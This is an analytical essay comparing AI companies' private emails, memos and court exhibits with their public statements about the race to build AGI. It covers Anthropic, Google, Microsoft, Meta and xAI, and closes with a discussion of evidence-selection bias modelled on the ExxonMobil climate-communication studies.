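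Anthropic has also signed contracts that make a slowdown expensive. In its filing of 10 November, it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with much of the spending running to 2045. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. In 2023, Anthropic had put the cost of reaching the front at $1 billion over 18 months. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, calculated by subtracting the six-month figure from the nine-month figure, was about $16.9 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. If sales stayed at that level, the payments due in the coming year would slightly exceed its revenue, before any other expenses.

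The contracts don't prove that Amodei was insincere. Much of this computing will serve existing customers, and a developer could keep selling its current models while taking longer to develop the next ones. Observer also reported his view that Anthropic had shown "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". But the commitments give the company a large financial stake in continued growth, which has so far come from releasing better models. On 9 November, the day before it disclosed the new total, Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

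Ordinary shareholders would have little power to make Anthropic move faster. Under the proposed structure, Amodei and his six co-founders would control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect a majority of the board. Anthropic can present this as protection for its mission against investors who want faster returns. But the founders would also find it hard to blame shareholders if Anthropic keeps racing after the offering.

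## Do Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI show the same pattern?

OpenAI and Anthropic recruited staff and raised money partly on promises about safety, so their private arguments for speed were bound to attract attention. The other four companies made different promises. Google and Microsoft were giant businesses long before they sold chatbots, Meta campaigned for models that anyone could download, and Musk founded xAI after years of public warnings about AI. If all four kept quiet about the same things as OpenAI and Anthropic, competition is the likely cause; otherwise, those two companies' safety promises probably explain more.

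Courts and reporters have released only a few relevant documents from each of these four companies, and some were written many months before or after the nearest public statement. The results below are therefore less certain than those for OpenAI's founders.

| Company | Private evidence | Writer and readers | Nearest public statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Memo, February 2025: "the final race to AGI is afoot" | Co-founder Sergey Brin to hundreds of AI staff | Hassabis, May 2024: DeepMind's goal is to build AGI | Match on the goal, omission of the race |
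| Microsoft | Email, June 2019: Microsoft is "multiple years behind" | Chief technology officer Kevin Scott to Nadella and Bill Gates | Announcement of the OpenAI investment, July 2019 | Omission |
| Meta | Message, October 2023: "win this race" | Vice-president Ahmad Al-Dahle to a researcher | Zuckerberg's letter on open models, July 2024 | Match on the ambition, change of emphasis |
| Meta | Email, undated: a pirated library is "essential" for top scores | A product director to the vice-president of AI research | Release of Llama 3, April 2024 | Omission |
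| xAI | Company registration, 9 March 2023 | Musk, as director | Open letter asking for a pause, March 2023 | Omission |

### Google: a co-founder's memo

Brin stepped down as president of Google in 2019 but kept a seat on the board, according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. He became more active in the company's AI work from early 2023. In late February 2025 he sent a memo to the DeepMind staff who build Gemini. *The New York Times* first reported the memo, and The Verge then published the text in *Google's co-founder tells AI staff to stop "building nanny products"*.

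Brin told the staff that "competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google had all the ingredients to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended working 60 hours a week, coming to the office every weekday and using simpler technical solutions, and he complained about waiting 20 minutes to run a bit of code. Fortune reported that he also warned that working more than 60 hours could lead to burnout, and criticised a few colleagues who "put in the bare minimum to get by".

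The *Times* said that Brin's memo did not change Google's official rule of at least three days a week in the office, so what it said about working hours was only his advice. It is harder to say whose view of AGI the memo expressed. Hassabis runs DeepMind, and Brin held no executive title that would let him set its policy. But Brin was a co-founder and board member, so staff had good reason to give his views more weight than an ordinary colleague's.

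Google's goal was already public. At the company's developer conference in May 2024, Hassabis repeated that DeepMind's goal was "building AGI", which he defined as a system with human-level cognitive capabilities, according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'*. Brin added the idea of a final race that Google had to win. He did not explain why it was final or argue that the world would be safer if Google won. Altman and Musk had made that kind of safety argument about Google in 2015.

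The memo's last point comes closest to safety. Brin complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", a punt being a refusal to answer. The complaint is weak evidence that he wanted staff to drop Google's long-standing promise to develop AI responsibly in order to win. Many filters on a consumer chatbot block answers that are merely rude or disputed, and loosening these has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. An instruction to shorten the tests before a release would be much stronger evidence, but no such instruction has become public.

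Google's leaders have since talked about some of this openly. In a Fortune article (2026), Hassabis called the founders' hands-on return "fantastic" and credited it with helping to secure the resources to train huge models. Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that he had felt himself "spiraling" in retirement. This is compatible with the explanation in his memo, where he was telling other people why they should work harder rather than explaining his own return to work.

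In the other well-known Google leak, a memo made public in May 2023, a lower-ranking researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over freely available models. That spring, Anthropic was telling investors that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 would be impossible to catch. One employee's memo can't establish what Google believed, but it shows that not everyone inside the big laboratories believed the race was winner-takes-all.

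Musk's lawsuit has also produced a private message from Hassabis. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) identifies him as the unnamed critic who in January 2016 warned OpenAI's founders against open-sourcing AI and called their approach "actually very dangerous". The founders feared that Hassabis might become a dictator, but Sutskever largely agreed with his warning.

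Caution also suited Google, which had more to lose than OpenAI if AI developers published all their work. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping AI closed was wrong. Brockman had not yet spoken to them, so his impression is weak evidence of Google's motives. Hassabis may well have believed his warning, but the policy he recommended would also have protected his employer.

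### Microsoft: the email behind the OpenAI investment

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019 with the subject "Thoughts on OpenAI" (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Most of the four-page court exhibit is redacted.

In the readable part, Scott admitted he had been wrong to be highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing over "game-playing" stunts. He changed his mind when they used the same computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. As he studied the gaps between Google and Microsoft in model training, he became "very, very worried".

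Scott gave the example of BERT, a Google language model. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version, which had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though it had Google's design to follow. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so by Scott's count Google had a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, and Scott found Gmail's automatic sentence completion "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

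Nadella replied that evening, copying in the chief financial officer, Amy Hood. He called it a "very good email that explains, why I want us to do this". As chief executive, he turned one executive's worry into something close to company policy by adopting it as his own reason and sending it to Hood. None of the other documents from these four companies contains such a clear endorsement from a chief executive.

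Less than six weeks later, on 22 July, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and build supercomputers for it. In the announcement, Nadella spoke of making AI available to everyone while keeping safety central. Microsoft did not mention Google, or its own difficulty in copying a Google model. It therefore left out an important reason for the investment, and the dates are close enough to make this one of the firmest findings in the comparison.

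The omission is also fairly ordinary, since few companies announce a partnership by telling customers that their own engineers have fallen years behind. Scott's reasoning was mostly commercial. He wrote about search results and email, and the readable text doesn't discuss AGI or what might happen if the wrong company built it first. He was worried that Google was already ahead, and he wanted Microsoft to catch up. The missing pages may include the concern for safety that Nadella expressed in public, so the exhibit doesn't show that safety played no part.

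The exhibit's number begins with DX, the usual label for a defendant's exhibit, so Google's lawyers probably chose to submit the email. They were defending Google against the charge that it had unlawfully shut out competing search engines, and it helped them to show a competitor blaming its own weak infrastructure. Quartz reported that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment when the email came out.

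OpenAI also wanted the deal to help it compete with Google, which owns DeepMind. In October 2020, after Musk criticised OpenAI for giving Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model, Altman texted him that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Altman still thought Microsoft was the way to get the money "with the least compromise". In private, both partners explained their alliance by their fear of Google, but in public they talked first about its benefits to the world.

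### Meta: matching GPT-4

Writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* wanted to prove that it had trained its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. The internal messages they obtained also contain a good deal about competition. TechCrunch's *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI's GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025) reported on the messages when the court unsealed them that January.

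Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, wrote to the researcher Hugo Touvron in October 2023 that "our goal needs to be GPT-4". He added that Meta had 64,000 GPUs on the way and wrote, "We need to learn how to build frontier and win this race." He called Mistral, which also released open models, "peanuts for us". One executive told coworkers that Llama 3 was "literally all I care about".

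Al-Dahle ran the division that built Llama, so his target was probably the division's too. But he was writing to one researcher, and his message reads like a manager's encouragement. He didn't explain in it why winning mattered.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his main argument for open models in a letter in July 2024. He argued that openness was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. He also made clear that Meta wanted to be first, saying that Llama 3 was competitive with the most advanced models and that he expected later versions "to become the most advanced in the industry" starting the following year.

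In the letter, Meta presented itself as the champion of open models against closed ones. In private messages, its AI leaders measured themselves against OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their models closed, and had little interest in the best-known competitor that shared Meta's stated commitment to openness. This is only a difference in emphasis, and it is less telling because the message and the letter were written nine months apart. Meta could also have wanted openness to win and concluded that it first had to build a model as good as GPT-4.

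A more serious gap concerns the training data. Touvron complained that Llama 2's mix of training text was bad, and he and Al-Dahle discussed clearing the way to use Library Genesis, or LibGen, an online collection of pirated books and papers. Al-Dahle asked whether there was anything Touvron had wanted to use "but couldn't for some stupid reason". *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI*, a report in The Verge, linked these plans directly to Meta's aim of catching up with GPT-4.

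According to Windows Central, Sony Theakanath, a director of product, wrote in an email to Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, that "Libgen is essential to meet SOTA numbers", meaning state-of-the-art test scores. He also wrote that OpenAI and Mistral were known to use the library, although he knew this only by word of mouth. Meta's generative AI group had approval to use it for Llama 3 on the condition that it remove files marked as pirated or stolen and not disclose that it had trained a model on the collection.

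When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that all the training text came from publicly available sources. If the group used LibGen as planned, this was literally true, since anyone can download a pirated library. But few readers would have guessed that "publicly available" could include pirated text, and Theakanath's conditions show that the omission was deliberate.

This email deserves more attention than Al-Dahle's talk of winning. In most of the six companies' documents, executives cite a competitor to argue for more money, more chips or longer hours. Here an employee cited a rumour about competitors to argue for doing something that Meta did not want to admit. The email was about copyright, but the same argument would work for skipping a safety test, because each company could point to what it had heard about the others.

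Meta has maintained that copyright law allows it to train models on books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's use of these authors' books was fair use on the evidence they had presented, but he left open a claim about how Meta had obtained and shared the files. The authors had already filed a largely unredacted brief on the judge's order, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey plaintiffs file unredacted version of brief for summary judgment against Meta* (2025) reported. More messages may still emerge, because in June 2026 the authors asked permission to search more employees' files and question more witnesses, in *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion for Leave* (2026).

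### xAI: a new company and a call to pause

Musk registered X.AI Corporation in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and was listed as its director, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. Later that month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories said AI laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked them to stop training powerful models for at least six months, as Capelouto (2023) reported in *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training*.

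Anyone could have looked up the registration, but reporters noticed it only after the letter had appeared. So for some weeks the public knew that Musk wanted everyone else to pause, without knowing that he had just founded a competitor.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk about this at the trial. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's running coverage. His answer explains why the letter did not bind him, but not why he kept quiet about the company. The Verge says he signed shortly before incorporating xAI. The Nevada filing is worse for Musk, because it shows that the company already existed when he signed.

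His signature was consistent with the registration, because the letter was aimed at laboratories training very powerful models, and a company a few weeks old was not training any. It could have spent the six months hiring researchers and ordering chips without breaking the proposed rule. But such a pause would have helped a newcomer more than anyone, since the leaders would have waited while it caught up. Readers who did not know about the company could not take that interest into account.

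Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar complaint in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while trying to accelerate his own effort. Hoffman had co-founded another AI company, Inflection, so he was criticising a competitor.

In June 2023 Musk admitted that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. This admission weakens the letter more than his silence does. People often sign petitions that they expect to fail, to draw attention to a problem. But if he expected the race to continue anyway, starting xAI was consistent with that expectation, and the letter gave the public a misleading idea of his plans.

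Jacobs reported that Musk told lawyers fear of AI had kept him from launching an AI company until 2023. But in November 2018, Musk wrote in an email to Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead". He explained that Tesla could spend billions of dollars a year on hardware, which gave it at least a small chance "to keep Google honest".

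That February, as he was leaving OpenAI's board, he had told Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. What he told the lawyers may be literally accurate, since Tesla was an existing car company and OpenAI was a nonprofit, but it would mislead a listener, because he did not stay out of the contest with Google in 2018. When he was planning OpenAI in November 2015, he treated the danger of AI as a reason to take part, writing to Altman that if AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief".

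OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, suggested to the jury that Musk worried more about AI safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Some of the exhibits are consistent with this. Musk feared DeepMind when Google owned it, and in May 2023, two months after registering xAI, he texted Altman that Microsoft might gain "de facto control over AGI". But Savitt had a reason to discredit a competitor, and his theory doesn't account for Musk warning about AI and giving $38 million to a nonprofit before he had an AI company.

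Musk controls xAI, so what he said in 2023 can reasonably be treated as the company's position at the time. It's less clear what its other leaders have said to each other since then.

### What xAI's own lawsuit has disclosed

xAI and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. They claim that Apple broke competition law when it built ChatGPT into the iPhone. A case about competition between chatbots ought to be a rich source of xAI's internal messages about its rivals, but very few have come out.

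OpenAI (2026) told the court in February that xAI had handed over a few corporate policies but no internal documents about the substance of its claims. It attached a sworn statement from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said senior leaders discussed business "almost exclusively" on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. He said Musk set their exchanges to delete within a week. The exchanges covered xAI's strategy and how Grok compared with OpenAI's products, and he said executives set the most sensitive messages to delete soonest.

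OpenAI called this the systematic and intentional destruction of evidence. xAI formally denied that its executives had used such tools for relevant messages, saying it was not aware of any. OpenAI replied that nobody can find messages that have disappeared.

The former finance chief now works for OpenAI, and the brief is one side's argument, so his account needs support from other sources. Two court findings offer some. In 2022 a Delaware judge concluded that Musk's associates had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves during his dispute with Twitter. In September 2025 the court in *Musk v. Altman* found that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with the text messages Musk produced. Google has faced similar criticism over deleted chats. If the former finance chief's account is accurate, much of what xAI's leaders wrote about their competitors in the middle of 2025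 no longer exists.

Some of it may survive in other accounts. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray ruled that OpenAI could have Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email searched, partly because of evidence that an xAI finance chief had sent company updates to his SpaceX address. Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order and refused to suspend it, according to HNGN's *Judge Denies xAI Bid to Block Access to Musk Emails* (2026). At the start of June, he had set no deadline for handing over the emails, and xAI had said it would comply with final orders.

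The company, by then called SpaceXAI, later settled with Apple but kept suing OpenAI. OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement terms, arguing that they might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

Musk asked Zuckerberg to help finance xAI's bid of about $97 billion for OpenAI, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports, citing a filing in a different case. The request is hard to reconcile with Musk's long-standing fear of concentrated control over AI, because it would have given the head of Meta a part in xAI's purchase of a third frontier developer.

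### How the six companies compare

There is an industry pattern in a limited sense. In private, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta compared themselves with named competitors, and their public statements closest in date usually left out the names. Brin wrote to Google's staff about competition and a final race, Anthropic's fundraising deck forecast a lead that nobody could close, and xAI's former finance chief said its leaders compared Grok with OpenAI's products. The feared competitor changed over time. OpenAI's founders and Microsoft's executives worried about Google in the 2010s, and OpenAI began partly as an answer to it. By 2023 Meta was chasing OpenAI's GPT-4, and by 2025 one of Google's founders was calling for longer hours because competition had become so intense.

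How much it matters that a company left something out of its public statements depends on what it had promised. Microsoft never told the public that it would stand aside for a safer project, so Scott's alarm about Gmail does little damage to its credibility. Brin's memo is blunter than anything in the published part of Anthropic's fundraising deck, but Google's private and public statements differ less than Anthropic's, because Google had said openly that it was building AGI and had not offered a theory of why racing was dangerous. Zuckerberg said publicly that he meant Meta to have the most advanced models.

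xAI is closer to OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk asked the whole industry to stop and said why a race was dangerous, and the public was entitled to know that he had just entered it. His case suggests that the size of the gap has less to do with a company's age or legal form than with whether its leader has claimed to be more careful than the others.

Google and Microsoft may look consistent partly because so little of their private discussion of AGI has come out. Nobody has published years of correspondence between Hassabis, Brin and Google's chief executive, or the redacted pages of Scott's email. A lawsuit like Musk's could make more of this material public.

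A small gap between what a company says in private and in public is also a poor measure of good conduct. A company that promises nothing about safety can talk about winning in both settings without being inconsistent, while doing as much as any other company to speed up the race. OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's *Core Views* gave outsiders a standard to hold the companies to. If critics object only to inconsistency, the easiest way for a frontier developer to avoid criticism is to promise less.

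## How much can selected emails and leaks prove about motives?

A released email is good evidence of what someone wrote and when. Whether it also shows why a company acted depends on who chose it for release, what is missing from it, whom it was written for, and whether the writer spoke for the company. Each of these factors can lead to a wrong conclusion about motives, and each has already affected a document from one of the six companies.

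### Who chose the documents

In a filing before the trial, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted in 2017 that any new body remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the call notes they quoted, Musk added that it should also be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a for-profit company. OpenAI published fuller notes in January 2026, with the filing's words in blue and the words OpenAI wanted readers to notice in red. The fuller notes correct the filing by including Musk's remark about a for-profit company, which is an important omission. But OpenAI chose where the extract began and ended, and its extract from Brockman's diary in the same post also leaves out some text.

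OpenAI also runs a page about Musk that offers "the facts and key events for anyone who wants to examine them for themselves" and, in the next sentence, blames his lawsuits on jealousy and regret. The timeline OpenAI published in December 2024 starts in November 2015, six months after Altman's email about getting to AGI before Google. Even if every document in it is genuine, a timeline that starts there can leave readers with a poor idea of why the founders started the company.

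Journalists then make their own selection. Transformer picked what it called "juicy nuggets" from the founders' emails and quoted Brockman and Sutskever's doubts about Altman and Musk. It left out their admission that the prospect of money had influenced them too, though that admission is a large part of why their email is credible.

The legal dispute also affects which documents become public. Because Gonzalez Rogers limited discussion of AI's dangers at the trial, lawyers had little reason to show the jury messages about safety tests, so the shortage of such exhibits is weak evidence that executives seldom wrote them. The verdict was based on the filing deadline and didn't settle which side had selected documents more fairly.

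A single damaging line in a firm's emails may prove little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose such a line occurs in 0.2 percent of one firm's emails and 1 percent of another's, and a lawyer searches 1,000 emails from each. The lawyer will very probably find at least one to read to the jury in either case, since the chance is about 86 percent at the first firm (1 − 0.998^1000) and over 99 percent at the second. Someone who started from even odds about which firm was being searched, and learned only that the lawyer had found such a line, could raise the probability that it was the worse firm only to about 54 percent.

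The number of damaging lines is much more informative. On average the search would find 2 at the first firm and 10 at the second, and finding 8 would be roughly 130 times as likely at the second. This calculation treats each email as independent, which is too simple because one angry thread can contain a dozen bad lines. But the public usually sees a damaging line without learning how many others there were. The published extracts from Brockman's diary, for example, include his line on $1 billion but don't show how often he wrote about money in the rest of the journal.

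### Blacked-out lines and missing replies

Redactions in the *OpenAI Email Archives* limit what two of Musk's messages can prove about his motives. In August 2017 he wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and that "This is the triggering event", but the start of the message is redacted, so the email alone doesn't show what event made him want to move. On 26 December 2018 he told his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google without dramatic change. He then wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of", followed by a redacted name. Hassabis is a reasonable guess, but the surviving text doesn't confirm it.

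Replies are also missing from the archive. Musk answered Altman's first proposal with "Probably worth a conversation". The next message is from a month later, when Altman already had a mission, a building and five proposed governors in mind. If they discussed Google in between, the archive has no record of it.

Readers of the archive disagreed about what such silences mean. One wrote that "Power talk happens on the phone for paper trail reasons", but also concluded from the lack of ethical debate in leaked emails that leaders never really have that debate. If leaders discuss power on the phone, they could have debated ethics there too, so the lack of debate in the emails doesn't show that it never happened. Another reader objected that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and met him in 2015. That shows that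 the emails are a poor record of what they thought about, though it doesn't prove that ethics influenced their decisions.

Missing text mostly weakens claims about which reason mattered most. Scott's heavily redacted 2019 email, for instance, shows that Google's lead was one reason for Microsoft to invest in OpenAI, but not that it was the main one.

### Writing for a particular reader

Altman sent his 2015 proposal to Elon Musk, a rich man who feared Google's DeepMind and whose support Altman wanted. Altman therefore had a reason to mention Google whether or not beating it was his own main aim.

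A second invented example shows how much the intended reader matters. In it, someone writes to a donor, and the odds start even that rivalry is the writer's main motive. A writer who mainly cares about rivalry would include a line about beating a competitor with probability 0.8. A writer with some other main motive would include it with probability 0.5, because the donor wants to hear it. After reading the line, the probability that rivalry was the main motive is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, which is only 12 percentage points higher than before.

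Now suppose the donor has no interest in competitors, so the second writer would include the line with a probability of only 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.8 divided by 1.0, or 0.80. The same line is much better evidence when the writer had no need to please anyone with it.

Private documents are most useful when the writer had something to lose by sending them. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk an email titled "Honest Thoughts", in which they expressed their fear of an AGI dictatorship. Nine minutes later he replied that he'd had enough and was cutting off his money. They had good reason to expect a bad reaction, so it's hard to explain the fear they expressed as flattery.

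Altman's message to Musk the next morning is weaker evidence. Musk had just told his co-founders to leave or carry on as a nonprofit, and Altman wrote, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" About six weeks later, in notes that OpenAI published, Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". He said his own views were weakly held and mattered much less than making them happy. He may have been sincere both times, if he mildly preferred a nonprofit but was willing to give way. But someone who had read only the message to Musk would think Altman was much more committed to the nonprofit than he was.

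Fundraising decks such as Anthropic's have the same weakness, since investors like to hear that nobody will catch the leaders. Memos to staff have it too. Brin wanted Google's engineers to work longer hours, so he had a reason to call the race final even if he privately expected it to go on for years.

### One person and the company

The *OpenAI Email Archives* includes a note that Shivon Zilis sent Musk in August 2017 about what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. She called it the "distillation of that random walk of a conversation" and said she wasn't advocating any of it. She wrote that their non-negotiable demand "seems to be" that no single person should ever have absolute control of AGI. This was one adviser's impression of what two of the four founders had said over a weekend, though a lawyer could quote it as OpenAI's position.

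Readers can reasonably treat one person's words as company policy if somebody with authority adopted them and the company then acted accordingly. Scott's email meets this standard, because Nadella endorsed it and Microsoft then invested. Karpathy's warning about helping Google and the Google researcher's 2023 memo on open models do not. Brin's memo falls in between, since he had influence over DeepMind but didn't run it.

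### Private does not mean sincere

Brockman testified that his journal was "stream of thought", a place to "puzzle things out", and that it contained contradictory statements, according to Piedmont Exedra. That description was convenient for a defendant, but the journal supports it. The entry in which he called wanting Musk out "the true answer" also records that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out". They didn't remove Musk, so the entry probably expressed a real wish but not a decision.

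People also have reasons to be insincere in private. They may flatter a boss, encourage a tired team or convince themselves that a selfish decision is noble. Writing privately removes only the pressure to manage the public's reaction. Some public statements, such as those in a prospectus, are more reliable than a manager's private message to a colleague.

### How researchers compared ExxonMobil's documents

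The oil company ExxonMobil faced a similar accusation in 2015, when journalists reported that its scientists had long understood climate change while the company cast doubt on it in public. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking. It published some of the documents and told people to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind." Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up that challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

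They collected 187 documents: 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications, and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in *The New York Times* written like opinion pieces. The internal documents included those journalists had found and those the company had offered in its defence. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both or took no position. One author coded every document. As a check, both authors separately coded 36 documents chosen at random, and they agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of them.

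Among the documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. The authors also found 24 documents, seven of them internal, that mentioned the risk that climate policy could leave the company with oil and gas it couldn't sell. None of the advertorials mentioned this risk. The authors concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public but had not suppressed its research.

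The figure for internal documents depends heavily on one judgement. The study treated doubt about whether the climate was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt about whether humans were the cause as reasonable until 1995, because a United Nations scientific panel reached those conclusions in those years. Without this allowance, 61 percent of the internal documents that took a position both acknowledged climate change and doubted it. Most of the internal documents were also older than the advertorials, so an honest change of mind could explain the gap between them. That's unlikely, because the scientific evidence was getting stronger while the advertorials expressed doubt, and the company's own scientists were publishing papers that contradicted the advertorials in the same years.

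ExxonMobil's vice-president for research, Vijay Swarup, published a formal objection to the Harvard study in 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he argued that the study had used advertorials by Mobil, a separate company until the 1999 merger, to show that Exxon was inconsistent. He also said that the study covered a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, cherry-picked by the campaign group Greenpeace, and cited a critical review of the study's methods.

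Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that they had named the company behind each advertorial. They said that most of the others had nothing to do with climate change, and that ExxonMobil had paid for the critical review, which Swarup did not disclose. They also produced a 1983 Mobil report warning that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. (The company has complained in turn that a Rockefeller charity helped to fund their study.)

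In an addendum the same year, Supran and Oreskes widened their search to 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 that took a position between 1989 and 2004 on whether climate change was real and human-caused, 72 percent expressed doubt. That is still a large majority, though lower than the original 81 percent, and it answers the complaint about cherry-picking well. Swarup's point about Mobil was stronger, because what one company knew can't show that another was dishonest. The Mobil report largely fills that gap in the original study.

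### What an AI version would need

An AI study could begin in the same way, by pooling the documents that each side released. The *OpenAI Email Archives* already does this for the founders' emails. But combining two biased selections doesn't produce a random sample, and researchers would need something close to one to count how often executives used race reasoning. They would need, for example, every message about strategy that certain executives sent in certain months. Only the companies have all of those messages, though opposing lawyers have the ones covered by discovery. The sample would also have to be large. At the invented rates used earlier, 100 emails from the better firm would contain an average of 0.2 damaging lines, and 100 from the worse firm would contain an average of one, which is too few to tell the firms apart.

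The coders would record whether each document names a competitor, whether it argues for building faster because of that competitor, and what other reasons it gives. At least two people should code every document, ideally without knowing which company it came from. To measure changes of emphasis, they could borrow from *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021), which used software to find terms and topics that ExxonMobil overused or avoided in public.

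Emails and press releases also differ for ordinary reasons. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares essays for the general public by the heads of two competing AI companies, and explains that differences are easier to interpret when texts are of the same type and period. A study of private and public documents can't match them by type, but it could check whether the same companies leave more out of announcements about competition than out of routine ones, such as the opening of a new office.

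Supran and Oreskes could compare what ExxonMobil said with what climate scientists knew at the time. There is no similar scientific benchmark for Altman's reasons for founding OpenAI, so a study of AI companies could measure how consistent a company's accounts were but would have no obvious way to determine which was true.

Such a study may exist, but the closest published work from 2025 and 2026 uses only public documents. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) coded OpenAI's public statements over time and found that safety and risk dominated them. Their results could supply the public half of a comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on whether their public disclosures show that they kept their promises. For example, IBM gets credit by default for labelling AI-made images and audio, because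 its main models produce neither. Readers can see a rule like that and apply it to every company, even if they disagree with it, which they can rarely do with the criteria a reporter used to choose quotations.

### How far to trust each comparison

The table rates how much confidence each result deserves. A high rating means that missing text is unlikely to change the result, and that the evidence is either close in date to the public statement or supported by other messages. Even with a high rating, no document here is good enough to prove a company's main motive. None of the comparisons showed a contradiction.

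| Private evidence | Public statement | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** Altman on beating Google, May 2015 | Launch post, December 2015 | Omission | High: launch-day messages name the same opponent |
| Brockman on neutrality, November 2015 | Launch post | Match on aims, omission of the link | High: same writer, three weeks apart |
| Musk on the $1 billion, November 2015 | Launch post | Match on the pledge, omission of the reason for its size | Medium: the other donors' promises are unknown |
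| Sutskever on openness, January 2016 | *Wired* answers, March 2016 | Match on safety, omission of recruitment | Medium: different writers |
| Musk on DeepMind, February 2016 | Comment for *The New York Times*, April 2016 | Match on concentrated power, omission of DeepMind | High: same writer, two months apart |
| Sutskever's hardware plan, July 2017 | Charter, April 2018 | Change of emphasis | Low: nine months apart |
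| "Honest Thoughts", September 2017 | Charter | Change of emphasis | Medium: costly to send, but seven months apart |
| Brockman's diary on $1 billion, September 2017 | Charter | Omission | Low: a personal motive, not a company's |
| Musk on the moral high ground, September 2017 | Charter | Omission | Low: he had left the board by April |
| Brockman's diary on the B-corp, November 2017 | Charter | Omission | Low: he was still undecided |
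| Brockman's diary on OpenAI's position, November 2017 | Charter | Change of emphasis | Low: ambiguous wording |
| Brockman on the moral high ground, January 2018 | Charter | Match on the race, omission of the tool | Medium: ten weeks apart, but written to a donor |
| Former directors and executives, 2026 | Board's statement, November 2023 | Match on the charge, omission of examples | Medium: several witnesses agree, but from memory |
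| **Anthropic:** fundraising deck, early 2023 | *Core Views*, March 2023 | Omission of the lasting lead, change of emphasis on timing | Medium: close in date, but only extracts are public |
| Moskovitz's recollection of a promise | *Core Views* | No document to compare | None |
| Amodei on Gulf money, July 2025 | Essay, October 2024 | Omission at most | Low: nine months apart |
| Draft Mythos announcement, March 2026 | Announcement, April 2026 | Match | High, but staff wrote the draft for publication |
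| **Google:** Brin's memo, February 2025 | Hassabis on AGI, May 2024 | Match on the goal, omission of the race | Low: different speakers, nine months apart |
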